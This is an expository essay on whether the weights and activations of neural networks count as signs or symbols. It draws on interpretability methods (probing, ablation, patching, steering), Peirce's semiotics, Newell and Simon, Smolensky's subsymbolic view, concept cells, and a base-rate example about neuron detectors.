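# Whether the weights and activations of neural networks are signs, and what single neurons show about meaning

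## Weights, activations and neurons

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each label the photograph could get. In a network that handles text, the input might be a numerical code for the words of a sentence, and the output a score for each word that could come next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern the steps, adjusting them over a very large set of examples until the outputs are mostly right. As a result, the people who build a network usually can't say how it arrives at a given answer.

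Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies neural networks by examining their internal states. Its researchers often say that a neuron, or a pattern across many neurons, "represents" dogs, French text, or the plural. Taken literally, this means that a piece of the program's arithmetic is a sign, something that stands for something else to an interpreter. Whether that is ever true depends partly on what the arithmetic is and partly on what the experiments behind such claims can establish.

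### One neuron by hand

A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one, its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if that is positive and zero if it isn't. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$a = \max(0,\ w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 - t)$$

Suppose the neuron belongs to a network that identifies dog breeds from photographs. It receives two inputs from earlier steps: $x_1$ is 1 if the photograph shows a long red coat and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 if it shows a spaniel's snout and 0 otherwise. Training has set the weights to $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ and the threshold to $t = 1$. Because each input is either 0 or 1, there are four possible cases.

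| Red coat ($x_1$) | Spaniel's snout ($x_2$) | $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

So the neuron is active only for a red coat without a spaniel's snout, which is decent evidence for an Irish setter. Inputs can also take values other than 0 and 1. For example, a coat reading of 1.5 with a snout reading of 0.5 gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the arrangement is realistic. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show that one positive and one negative connection are enough to make a neuron respond to one thing in the absence of another, and they find that trained image classifiers rely on such absences. Their main example is also the Irish setter.

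A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same incoming list, each with its own weights. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of class notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), works through a layer with three neurons, no thresholds and the incoming list (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. The second neuron's total is 1.57, and the third's is about −3.02, which the rule turns into 0. The layer's output is therefore (0.67, 1.57, 0), which the next layer takes as its input.

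Transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, contain layers of this kind with extra machinery around them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the relevant block as

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the incoming list, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are grids of weights, $b_1$ holds the thresholds with their signs flipped, $b_2$ is a constant list, and $\sigma$ is the cut-off at zero or some smoother relative of it. $W_1$ typically produces a much longer list than $h$. The entries of that longer list, after $\sigma$, are the activations of the block's neurons. $W_2$ then brings the list back to its original length, and the block adds the result to a running total, the residual stream, from which later blocks read. All this happens once for every word or word-piece in the text, so a single neuron has a separate activation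 at each position.

### What stays fixed and what changes

Weights are fixed once training ends. The setter neuron has the weights 2 and −1 for every photograph, while its activation is 1 for some photographs and 0 for others. Weights and activations are therefore quite different candidates for being signs, since an activation can at least vary with whether a dog is in front of the camera.

Transformers also contain attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text. The numbers that set how much one position draws on another are called "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each input.

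Researchers also study directions as well as single neurons. A direction is a fixed list of coefficients, one per neuron, and its reading is the sum of each activation multiplied by its coefficient. For the activations (0.67, 1.57, 0) from the layer above, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives a reading of about 1.66. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, so the direction (0, 1, 0) gives the second neuron's activation, 1.57. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) recount in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that the field turned toward directions because of growing evidence that individual neurons often respond to several concepts at once.

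Single neurons still deserve some attention because the cut-off at zero acts on each neuron's total separately. Mixing the totals first would change the cut-off's effect, so the network's behaviour depends on which quantities sit in which neuron. No step in the residual stream treats the entries one by one, so one could rotate the whole list and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the computation. Barez and colleagues say that the block's inner list, unlike the residual stream, has a "privileged basis".

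In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that would let the language model Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when drawn from the neurons inside the blocks than when drawn from the entries of the blocks' outputs. With a better selection method, around 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results. This supports using neurons as units of study, though needing 200 neurons for one task is far from having one neuron per concept.

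### Reading activations

The easiest way to examine a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for what the top ones share. This gives a quick guess at what activates the neuron, but the guess is often too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a neuron responds only to pets, the dogs and the cat will activate it, but they fit the description "animal" as well as they fit "pet". Someone who checks only those three images will therefore give both descriptions a perfect score. Checking the other three would show that "animal" is wrong, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are animals but don't activate the neuron.

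The choice of collection matters as well. In a well-known case from 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages they were sentences that open with a date, and among novels they had people pulling documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined, but also for 82% of randomly chosen directions, against 14% for random handfuls of sentences. Finding a pattern is evidently not much of an achievement. (Their "neurons" are entries of BERT's final output list, where no cut-off singles out individual entries, so the result may be harsher than it would be for neurons inside a block.)

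A neuron's top inputs also don't show what lowers its activation. For the setter neuron, they would all be red-coated dogs, which wouldn't reveal the negative weight on spaniels' snouts. Hesse and colleagues recommend also searching for the inputs that lower a neuron's activation most, which easily fixes this one problem.

Probing starts with a property the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input (German or not German, say), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which learns one weight per neuron, multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A neuron performs the same arithmetic, so a successful linear probe shows that a single further neuron could detect the property. A probe can also be restricted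 to one neuron. Feucht and Bau describe how Wes Gurnee and coauthors used such probes to find single neurons in language models that track whether a text is Python code.

A probe can't show that the network itself uses the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) offer the retina as a comparison in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify the object in view, and a sufficiently elaborate decoder could extract it, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to make the object's identity easy to read. Similarly, a powerful probe may do processing that the network never does. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information might be present in a format that the probe can't read.

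### Changing activations

Researchers test whether a state matters by changing it and watching the output. The crudest change is ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution by fixing its activation either at zero or at its average over many inputs. In a network that classifies scenes, David Bau and colleagues removed one unit that responded to snow, and accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9–10%, according to Feucht and Bau. This is good evidence that the network needed the unit for something to do with ski resorts, but weaker evidence about what the unit stood for, since snow, white slopes and plain brightness would all fit. Zero may also be a value the neuron hardly ever takes in normal use, in which case the damage partly results from the unusual value. Arora and colleagues prefer the average in their main tests for this reason. A lack of damage also doesn't prove that the removed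 component was unused. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a finding that later parts of a language model, normally inactive, can become active and compensate when an earlier part is removed.

Activation swapping, which most papers call activation patching, is more delicate. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", copies an activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the output shifts from "are" towards "is". The copied value comes from a real run, so it is one the neuron can take. Because the inputs differ only in number, an effect suggests that the activation is related to number rather than to parents. The result still depends on the experimenter's choices, among which *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the pair of prompts, the size of the piece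 swapped, and the measure used for the output.

Researchers also disagree about what swaps along a direction show. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that these swaps can create an illusion, because neurons that play no causal part in a normal run may acquire one during the swap. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) replies that such effects are facts about how networks work, and that a good method should uncover them. Both sides can agree that a swap shows how a state is able to affect the output. It remains open how much this reveals about what the state does in a normal run, which is what matters for claims about signs.

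Steering does not need a second input. The researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. Steering also works on small groups of neurons. To name the capital of the state a city is in, a model must first identify the state. Arora and colleagues located small sets of neurons for that intermediate step and changed the model's answer by altering their activations. Successful steering shows that the direction is one way to control the behaviour. But Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing, may not be the only or the whole way in which the model encodes refusal. The effect can also depend on context. Feucht and Bau report that in a network that generates pictures of churches, increasing the activations of the "door" units adds doors to the picture, but not in the sky.

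### Three claims that the word "represents" runs together

In the weakest sense of "represents", the setter neuron represents Irish setters if its activation correlates with their presence in the photograph. Almost anything represents something in this sense. Baker and colleagues note that, on a purely informational reading, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Top-activating inputs and probes provide evidence of correlation, and a linear probe also shows that the information is in a convenient format.

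A stronger claim is that the network uses the activation as a stand-in for setters. On this view, later layers have only this number to work from, and they raise the score for "Irish setter" because it is high. Only interventions test this directly, and they have to produce the effect the claim predicts, since random damage to a network also changes its output. People easily mistake correlation for use. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, observe that neuroscientists who say that neurons represent a stimulus also mean that those neurons matter to behaviour, although the field's popular experiments don't reveal causal chains.

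The strongest claim is that the activation means "Irish setter". Suppose someone shows the network a red fox. The fox has a long red coat and no spaniel's snout, so the neuron outputs 1 and the network classifies the photograph as "Irish setter". The activation is false of this photograph if it means "Irish setter", but not if it only carries information, because then it just correlates with a class of photographs that includes some foxes. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, holding that information is always true but a representation can be false. Philosophers disagree about how much the possibility of error should matter. Harding, in a 2023 paper on language processing, makes it one of her criteria for representation, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone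 explain nothing.

The fox and the setter produce the same activation with the same downstream effects, so interventions alone can't show why the response to the fox is a mistake. To explain this, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) appeals to the state's function within the larger system, which involves both the state's causal history and the parts of the system that later use it.

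## What makes something a sign or a symbol

A state may get its meaning from its function. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician who worked on signs from the 1860s until shortly before his death in 1914, asked the narrower question of what effect a thing must have to count as a sign. Semiotics, the study of signs, still relies on his answer. Computer scientists have since used one of his terms, "symbol", in a rather different sense, and much of the disagreement over whether neural networks contain symbols is about what the word means.

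### Peirce's definition

For Peirce, a sign belongs to a three-part relation with the object it stands for and an interpretant, which is the effect the sign produces in whoever or whatever interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* uses the example of a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, the mole is the object, and the interpretant is the gardener's understanding that a mole is around. The molehill is a sign of the mole because moles cause mounds of this type. Its colour matters little, because it varies with the soil. Likewise, if a neuron's activation is a sign, its size and cause make it one, and the chip that stores the number is irrelevant.

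In *What Is a Sign?* (1894), Peirce sorts signs by what connects them to their objects. An icon resembles its object, as an architect's drawing resembles a building. An index is physically connected to its object, as a weathercock is to the wind. A symbol depends on a convention or habit, and most words are symbols. A sign can be both an icon and an index. A photograph, for example, resembles its subject only because light forced it to correspond to the subject point by point.

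Peirce allowed the habit behind a symbol to be "acquired or inborn", but something a network has learned may still not be a symbol, because he also held that a symbol would have no connection to its object without the minds that use it. For example, nothing would tie the word "bird" to birds if nobody had ever used English. The interpreter of an index merely notices a connection that exists anyway, such as the wind turning a weathercock.

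In *Steps to a semiotic cognitive neuroscience*, Deacon (2022) argues that an arbitrarily chosen connection isn't enough to make something a symbol. He discusses a rat that learns to press a bar for water when a bell rings. The experimenter could have picked a buzzer instead, but the bell isn't a symbol for the rat, because the rat is relying on a real correlation between the bell and the water. For Deacon, a mark is a symbol only if convention fixes both the type of mark and the way it refers to its object. A military salute meets only the first requirement, so he classes it as a conventional index.

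### Symbols as tokens and symbols as conventions

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, defined "symbol" without reference to a community of users. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they described a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can combine into expressions, and processes that create, copy, alter and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

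In a payroll program, for example, the token "E17" might give access to one employee's record. A rule can copy the token into a list of people to pay, and another rule can go through the list and pay them. The token's shape doesn't matter as long as the program can tell it from "E18". Newell and Simon proposed that physical symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Their condition on designation is fairly easy to meet, since many states make a system's behaviour depend on something. Neural networks have more trouble with the requirement for distinct tokens that rules can copy and recombine. (What it takes for a token's structure to matter is a large part of the problem of encoding relations.)

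In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Adam Santoro and coauthors return to the idea that symbols depend on convention. They argue that something is a symbol only for those who take part in the convention that gives it its meaning. Taking part comes in degrees, and the evidence for it is behavioural, namely whether a person or machine can take up a convention, make a new one, or adjust when the meaning shifts.

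A symbol should also be distinguished from the internal state that encodes it. Silver and Mitchell, in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023), define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. When someone reads the word "peach", they argue, the brain produces one pattern of activity for the string of letters and another for the concept. An actual peach produces the concept pattern more directly, and the pattern for the letters may or may not follow. So a network could encode a symbol without the code itself being a symbol.

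### Four cases

An edge-detecting neuron in an image network might take the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.2. It would output 0.4 for a bright pixel beside a dark one, with values of 0.9 and 0.3, and 0 for two equally bright pixels.

The other cases come from a language model. The model has a table with one list of numbers, or vector, for each word or word-piece it accepts. When "dog" occurs in the text, the model looks up its vector and passes it to the first layer. At the output, the model scores words, and a program picks one and prints it. The layers in between may contain a direction whose reading rises when the text is favourable ("a wonderful film") and falls when it is hostile.

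| Case | Peirce | Newell and Simon | Santoro and coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-detecting neuron | Index of a change in brightness | Neither index nor symbol: a graded quantity | Not a symbol: no convention |
| Vector for an input word | Index of the word's occurrence | Nearly a symbol: one of a fixed stock, until later layers blend it | Not a symbol, though the word is one for its writer |
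| Output word | Symbol | Symbol: a distinct token that can return as input | Symbol for its readers; disputed for the model |
| Sentiment direction | Index of favourable or hostile wording | Neither index nor symbol: a graded quantity | Not a symbol: no convention |

The entries under Peirce's name assume that something interprets the state, which still needs an argument. If something does, the internal states count as indices. The edge neuron's activation would still vary with brightness if someone deleted every later layer. A whole grid of such neurons also produces something like an outline drawing, so the grid may be an icon as well as an index, like a photograph. The vector for "dog" is causally linked to the occurrence of the word, but it is linked to dogs through the people who write English.

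The sentiment direction is an index of wording, and only indirectly of the writer's attitude. A sarcastic "wonderful" would register as positive even though the writer's attitude is negative. The direction fits Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol poorly. The model's behaviour depends on the wording through the direction, which is roughly what they meant by designation, but no rule treats the direction's reading as a token to copy into an expression.

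Only the output word is clearly a symbol, and it is one because people read it. Output can also serve as an index. Deacon gives the example of a screen that suddenly fills with random characters, which indicates a malfunction and symbolises nothing. It is harder to say whether the word is also a symbol for the model. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to call the spare laptop "Bruno", and the chatbot does so correctly for the rest of the conversation. This is some evidence that the chatbot takes part in a convention, by Santoro and coauthors' standard, but by Deacon's it may only show a learned pairing, like the rat's, which would make the name an index.

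### Whether later layers interpret activations

The case for calling activations signs rests on three premises.

1. A state that tracks an object is a sign of it if, and only if, something interprets the state.
2. Later layers respond to an activation in a way that depends on what the activation tracks.
3. A response of that kind is interpretation.

If all three are true, activations are signs, and the later layers interpret them.

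Peirce gives good support for the first premise. Robert Marty has collected dozens of his definitions of a sign, written between 1865 and 1911. In one from 1873, Peirce says that a thing is "at least a symptom" if it has distinguishing qualities of its own and is really affected by its object, but that it becomes a sign only when someone uses it as one. Several later definitions require only that the thing be capable of producing an interpretant, so a molehill in a field nobody visits would qualify. Actual use is the better requirement for networks, because a researcher's probe could read almost any activation, and under the later definitions almost every activation would then be a sign of whatever the probe could recover.

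The second premise is true as a claim about how the later weights came to be what they are, but false as a claim about a single run. Suppose a later step multiplies the setter neuron's activation by 3 and adds the result to the score for "Irish setter". An activation of 1 adds 3 to the score whether the photograph shows a setter or the red fox, so within a single run the response depends only on the number. It depends on setters only through training. If people had labelled all the setter photographs "fox", the same neuron, with the same weights, might have ended up raising the score for "fox" instead. Retraining a copy of the network on switched labels would test this. Even as a claim about training, the premise is false of any neuron that correlates with something but has no effect on later layers.

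Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In a 1902 definition from Marty's collection, Peirce makes no reference to human thought and says that a sign brings its interpretant into the same sort of correspondence with the object that the sign itself has. The score for "Irish setter" fits this quite well, since it rises for setters as the activation does, and the activation makes it rise. At about the same time, Peirce wrote that consciousness didn't seem essential to understanding a sign. In a 1908 letter he defined a sign by its effect "upon a person", but he called those words "a sop to Cerberus", added because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Deacon also replaces the inner observer with a physical process in which signs produce further signs.

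The interpretant doesn't have to be a thought either. Jappy (2024), in *Pragmatism, logic, and manuscript R318*, discusses a 1907 example of Peirce's in which an officer shouts "Ground arms!" and the interpretant is the slamming of musket butts on the ground. This makes a change in a score seem less odd as an interpretant. But in the same manuscript, Peirce requires every sign to first produce a feeling through which the interpreter takes the sign in, and there is little reason to think a step that multiplies by 3 involves such a feeling. That requirement may not deserve much weight, since Jappy finds the manuscript inconsistent on other points and notes that Peirce had abandoned its approach within a year.

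A more serious difficulty is that Peirce's definition of sign action, which Jappy quotes, requires the sign, object and interpretant to cooperate in a way that doesn't break down into actions between pairs. A network seems to involve only actions between pairs, since the photograph changes the activation and the activation changes the score. Raposa (2025), in *On the naturalist foundations of any truly general theory of signs*, explains the requirement with Peirce's example of a gift. If one person puts something down and another happens to pick it up, nothing has been given, because giving involves a purpose that connects the two acts.

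Training supplies some connection of this sort. It adjusts the weights of the setter neuron and the later step together to reduce the same errors, so it is no accident that the later step uses the number the neuron sets. But reducing errors may be the purpose of the people who trained the network rather than the network's own.

Peirce also wrote in 1910 that an interpreter must already be acquainted with the object in some other way, since otherwise the sign couldn't direct attention to it. Later layers receive activations from many other neurons, but these all derive from the same photograph. A defender could reply that the later weights were learned from thousands of earlier photographs, and Peirce did allow the acquaintance to be indirect. But this stretches "acquaintance" a long way and is probably the weakest point in the argument.

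A network's activations may be signs even though the network has a last layer. In Peirce's earliest account, every interpretant is itself a sign and so needs an interpretant of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if such a chain stops, the final item isn't a sign, so it can't be the interpretant of the item before it, which therefore isn't a sign either, and so on back to the start. On this account, if nobody read a network's output, none of the activations that led to it would be signs. But scholars disagree about whether Peirce kept this requirement, and in a 1904 letter he said that, in the broadest sense of "sign", an interpretant need not be one.

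### The researcher's reading and the thermostat

The main objection to calling weights and activations signs is that only the researcher interprets them. Deacon sees computation as a redescription of what a machine does, in which a designer or user assigns meanings to the machine's states from outside. Similarly, he argues that when a network learns to tell spoken words from other sounds, people decide in advance which answers count as correct, and training builds their decisions into the connections.

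Some semiotic work on neural networks locates signs in what researchers see. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2020) treats saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an image that matter to a network, as signs that merge into a "supersign" from one layer to the next. Its evidence is a fall in the maps' spatial entropy, a measure of how spread out their information is. This fall is a real property of the maps, but it would be the same whether or not any later layer used them as signs. Moreover, researchers compute saliency maps in order to look at them.

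Researchers can also easily assign meanings to a network from outside. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) remark that without a principled way of matching logical statements to networks, every network would represent all possible logical knowledge. If a network's states had meaning only because a researcher read them a certain way, they could mean almost anything.

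The usual reply is that later layers would respond the same way with nobody watching. This is correct, so the activation's effects don't depend on how the researcher reads it. If the researcher relabels the setter neuron "autumn leaves", the network still classifies dogs as before. But the reply doesn't show that the effects amount to interpretation. It also doesn't answer part of Deacon's objection, because people decided on the training labels before anyone examined a neuron.

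The view that independence from onlookers makes an activation a sign has an awkward consequence: it should also make the position of a metal strip in an old thermostat a sign of cold to the furnace. The strip bends as the room cools and eventually closes a circuit that starts the furnace. Its position tracks the temperature, and the furnace responds in a way that suits the cold, even when nobody is at home.

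One option is to accept this and let "sign" cover any state that tracks something and has suitable effects because it does so. The setter neuron's activation would then be a sign in the same modest sense as the strip's position. Peirce hesitated over such cases. In a text of about 1906 in Marty's collection, he calls a Jacquard loom, in which punched cards control the threads, a "quasi-sign", and keeps "sign" for cases with the full three-way relation. He adds that how widely to apply the term is a question of words.

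Anyone who says that the network contains signs but the thermostat doesn't has to find a relevant difference between them. Learning is an obvious candidate, since training set the weights of the network's later layers, whereas an engineer wired the furnace to respond to the strip. But some thermostats learn their owners' habits. An engineer could also type the trained weights into a second network by hand. The two networks would behave identically on every photograph, so it would be strange if only one of them contained signs.

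Another possibility is that a sign must have a purpose. On a manuscript page transcribed at FromThePage, Peirce connects signs with ends, and he describes having an end as tending towards a certain kind of result without relying on a single mechanism. A simple thermostat fails this test because nothing takes over if its metal strip snaps. Some language models do better, since later parts can make up for a removed one. However, a heating system with a second strip and a second furnace would also pass.

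The strip's position also has only one effect, while an activation can feed into thousands of later neurons, where its effect depends on their other inputs. This difference is large, but it is one of degree. The argument from later layers therefore supports only the conclusion that the activations a network uses are indices to the rest of the network, roughly as the strip's position is an index to the furnace. To have content, activations would have to meet further conditions, such as the possibility of error.

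Recognising a sign as a sign is a further ability. Raposa separates thinking with signs, which many animals do, from thinking about them, which he takes to be distinctively human. His example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and had long responded to signals before she realised that one of them was a symbol for water. The argument from later layers gives no reason to think that a layer recognises an activation as a sign, and it doesn't depend on the layer doing so.

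### Below the level of symbols

None of this makes activations symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. Paul Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that they usually aren't, and that this is a strength of neural networks. (Connectionism models thinking with such networks.) He distinguished a conceptual level of description, which deals with dogs, coats and rules for telling breeds apart, from a lower, subsymbolic level, which deals with activations and the equations that govern them. On his account, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The exact laws are numerical and hold at the lower level, while rules stated in terms of concepts describe the same behaviour only approximately. In d'Avila Garcez and Odense's summary of the view, the basic units don't necessarily represent abstract properties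 that one can reason about with simple computational structures.

A small invented example has three neurons and three animals.

| Animal | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red fox | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black spaniel | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each animal has its own pattern, but no neuron is active for just one animal. Neurons 1 and 2 happen to have everyday descriptions, "red coat" and "dog". Neuron 3 is active for the fox and the spaniel and has no natural name, but it is as much a part of the patterns as the other two.

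David Chalmers made the distinction more precise in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992). He separated computational tokens, the items that a system's basic operations apply to, from representational tokens, the items that carry content. In a traditional program, a token such as DOG is both, since the rules manipulate it and it stands for dogs. In a subsymbolic system, the two are different items. The basic operations in the example apply to single activations, while the pattern (1, 1, 0) represents "Irish setter".

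Chalmers used this against John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible answers without understanding them. The argument draws on the intuition that shuffling tokens can't give them meaning. Chalmers thought this intuition was strongest when the tokens have no internal structure, like DOG. A pattern across many neurons has internal structure, which can reflect similarities among the things such patterns stand for. For example, the patterns for the setter and the fox share neuron 1 because both animals have red coats. This weakens the intuition but doesn't explain how a pattern comes to be about setters, which is the problem of symbol grounding.

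A subsymbolic network can still be described in logic. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe an exact equivalence between Hopfield networks, whose neurons influence one another until they settle into a stable state, and penalty logic, in which every sentence has a weight. The penalty for an assignment of true and false to the variables is the total weight of the sentences it violates, and the best assignments have the lowest penalty. Any Hopfield network can be rewritten as a set of such sentences, and vice versa. This equivalence doesn't by itself contradict Smolensky, because an exact symbolic description of the computation can exist without an exact description in terms of concepts. The sentences can be about which neurons are on, such as "if neuron 4 is on, neuron 9 is off", and needn't mention dogs or coats.

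Chalmers's distinction is about which parts of a network carry content, so it can apply differently within one network. A typical classifier has one output neuron for each label, and the two kinds of token coincide there. Deeper in the network, they may coincide for some neurons and not for others. The setter neuron, if a real network had one, would be a computational token that also had its own content. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, which suggests the opposite case, in which the network computes with each neuron separately but no single neuron has to stand for "plural".

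## Single neurons as signs for inputs

The setter neuron, if it existed in a real network, would be about the simplest sign a network could have, since one neuron would stand for one thing. Researchers could easily read a network made only of such neurons by labeling each neuron once and then following the labels from layer to layer.

The claim that a neuron stands for Irish setters is strongest when the neuron responds to setters in every form, responds to little else, and is necessary for recognising setters but for no other task. A neuron that responds only to colour photographs of setters might be responding to a shade of red. If it also responds to pencil drawings of setters and to the printed words "Irish setter", the breed is about the only thing its inputs share. If it does not respond to other inputs, that rules out a broader meaning such as "dog". Researchers can remove the neuron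 to test whether the network uses it. If the removal impairs only the recognition of setters, that suggests the neuron has no other function.

### Grandmother cells and concept cells

Neuroscientists were arguing about such neurons decades before anyone looked for them in artificial networks. In 1967 Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic neurons", each devoted to a familiar person or object. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin introduced the lasting name, "grandmother cells", in a humorous story he told his students at MIT. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds several thousand cells that respond only to a patient's mother, whether she appears in the flesh, in a photograph or in a caricature. He removes them all, which cures the patient's obsession with her, and then starts studying grandmother cells. The mother cells in the story would pass all three tests.

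In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. Faster firing would correspond to greater confidence that the pattern is present. On this view, the brain can represent "grandmother knitting by the window" by activating neurons for the grandmother, the knitting and the window together, so it doesn't need a neuron for the whole scene.

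The best-known evidence came from people with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed these patients pictures of people, animals, objects and places. Some neurons responded to very different pictures of the same person. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. These inputs seem to have little in common apart from Halle Berry. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

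They do less well on the other tests. A neuron that responded to photographs of Jennifer Aniston didn't respond to photographs of her with Brad Pitt, and Quian Quiroga later reported that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Researchers also couldn't remove a neuron from a patient to see which ability got worse.

Finding these neurons at all also counts against the idea that each person is represented by one dedicated neuron. Suppose the region has a billion neurons, one for each person, and the researchers record from 1,000 of them while showing pictures of 100 people. The expected number of matching neurons they would find is 100 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.0001, so they would have to repeat the experiment about 10,000 times to find one. Either many neurons respond to each person, or each neuron responds to many people. If each person had 100,000 dedicated neurons,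 for example, the expected number found would be 10. Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the code is sparse, with few neurons active for any one item, but that these aren't grandmother cells.

In a 2009 article in *Psychological Review*, Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists reject grandmother cells because they misunderstand how models with a local code behave. In these models, a unit dedicated to the word "dog" also becomes weakly active for "fog", because the two words share letters. A local code therefore predicts that a unit will respond somewhat to other inputs, and several neurons can be dedicated to the same item. Bowers concluded that recordings from single neurons fit local codes better than they fit the distributed codes that connectionist models often learn.

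David Plaut and James McClelland replied to Bowers in the same journal in 2010 that distributed codes can be sparse too, so selective neurons aren't evidence against distributed coding. They also objected that Bowers couldn't specify what a dedicated unit means. If the "dog" unit also responds to "fog", something has to make it a unit for "dog" rather than for words that look roughly like "dog". If a unit is said to stand for whatever activates it most, the answer depends heavily on which inputs someone happens to try, as the three unrelated sets of top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 show.

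The dispute is partly verbal, since both sides accept the same recordings. The substantive question is how the rest of the brain uses a weak response. It might ignore weak activity in the "dog" neuron as noise, or use it as part of the evidence that the word is "fog". Recordings alone can't show which.

Artificial networks are much easier to study, because researchers can record every neuron, show it a million images and then delete it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recount in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that Bowers and coauthors found strictly dedicated units in small networks that model short-term memory. Each of these units responded more strongly to every instance of one letter or word than to anything else. The units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it was given words one at a time. Bowers and coauthors think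 dedicated units prevent confusion when several items are active together. In the earlier example with three animals, the setter's pattern was (1, 1, 0), the fox's (1, 0, 1) and the spaniel's (0, 1, 1). If each neuron can only be on or off, any two of these animals together give (1, 1, 1), which doesn't show which two are present. With one neuron per animal, each pair gives a different pattern.

### A good detector that is usually wrong

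Even a low rate of false alarms can make a detector of something rare unreliable. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of Xs and on 1% of everything else, and that Xs make up 0.1% of inputs. Among a million inputs, it would fire on 950 Xs and 9,990 other inputs.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not X | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The neuron fires 10,940 times, and an X is present in only 950 of those cases:

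$$P(X \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

Only about 9% of the inputs that make the neuron fire are Xs. For that share to reach half, the neuron would have to fire on fewer than 0.1% of other inputs. The share also depends heavily on how common Xs are in the test set. If half the test images were Xs, 99% of the images that made the same neuron fire would be Xs.

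The neuron is still useful. When it fires, the probability that an X is present rises from 0.1% to almost 9%, and later layers can combine that with evidence from other neurons. This makes it a reasonably good index of X. But if each firing meant "X is present", more than nine out of ten firings would be false, which would be strange for a sign with that meaning.

### Why measures of selectivity disagree

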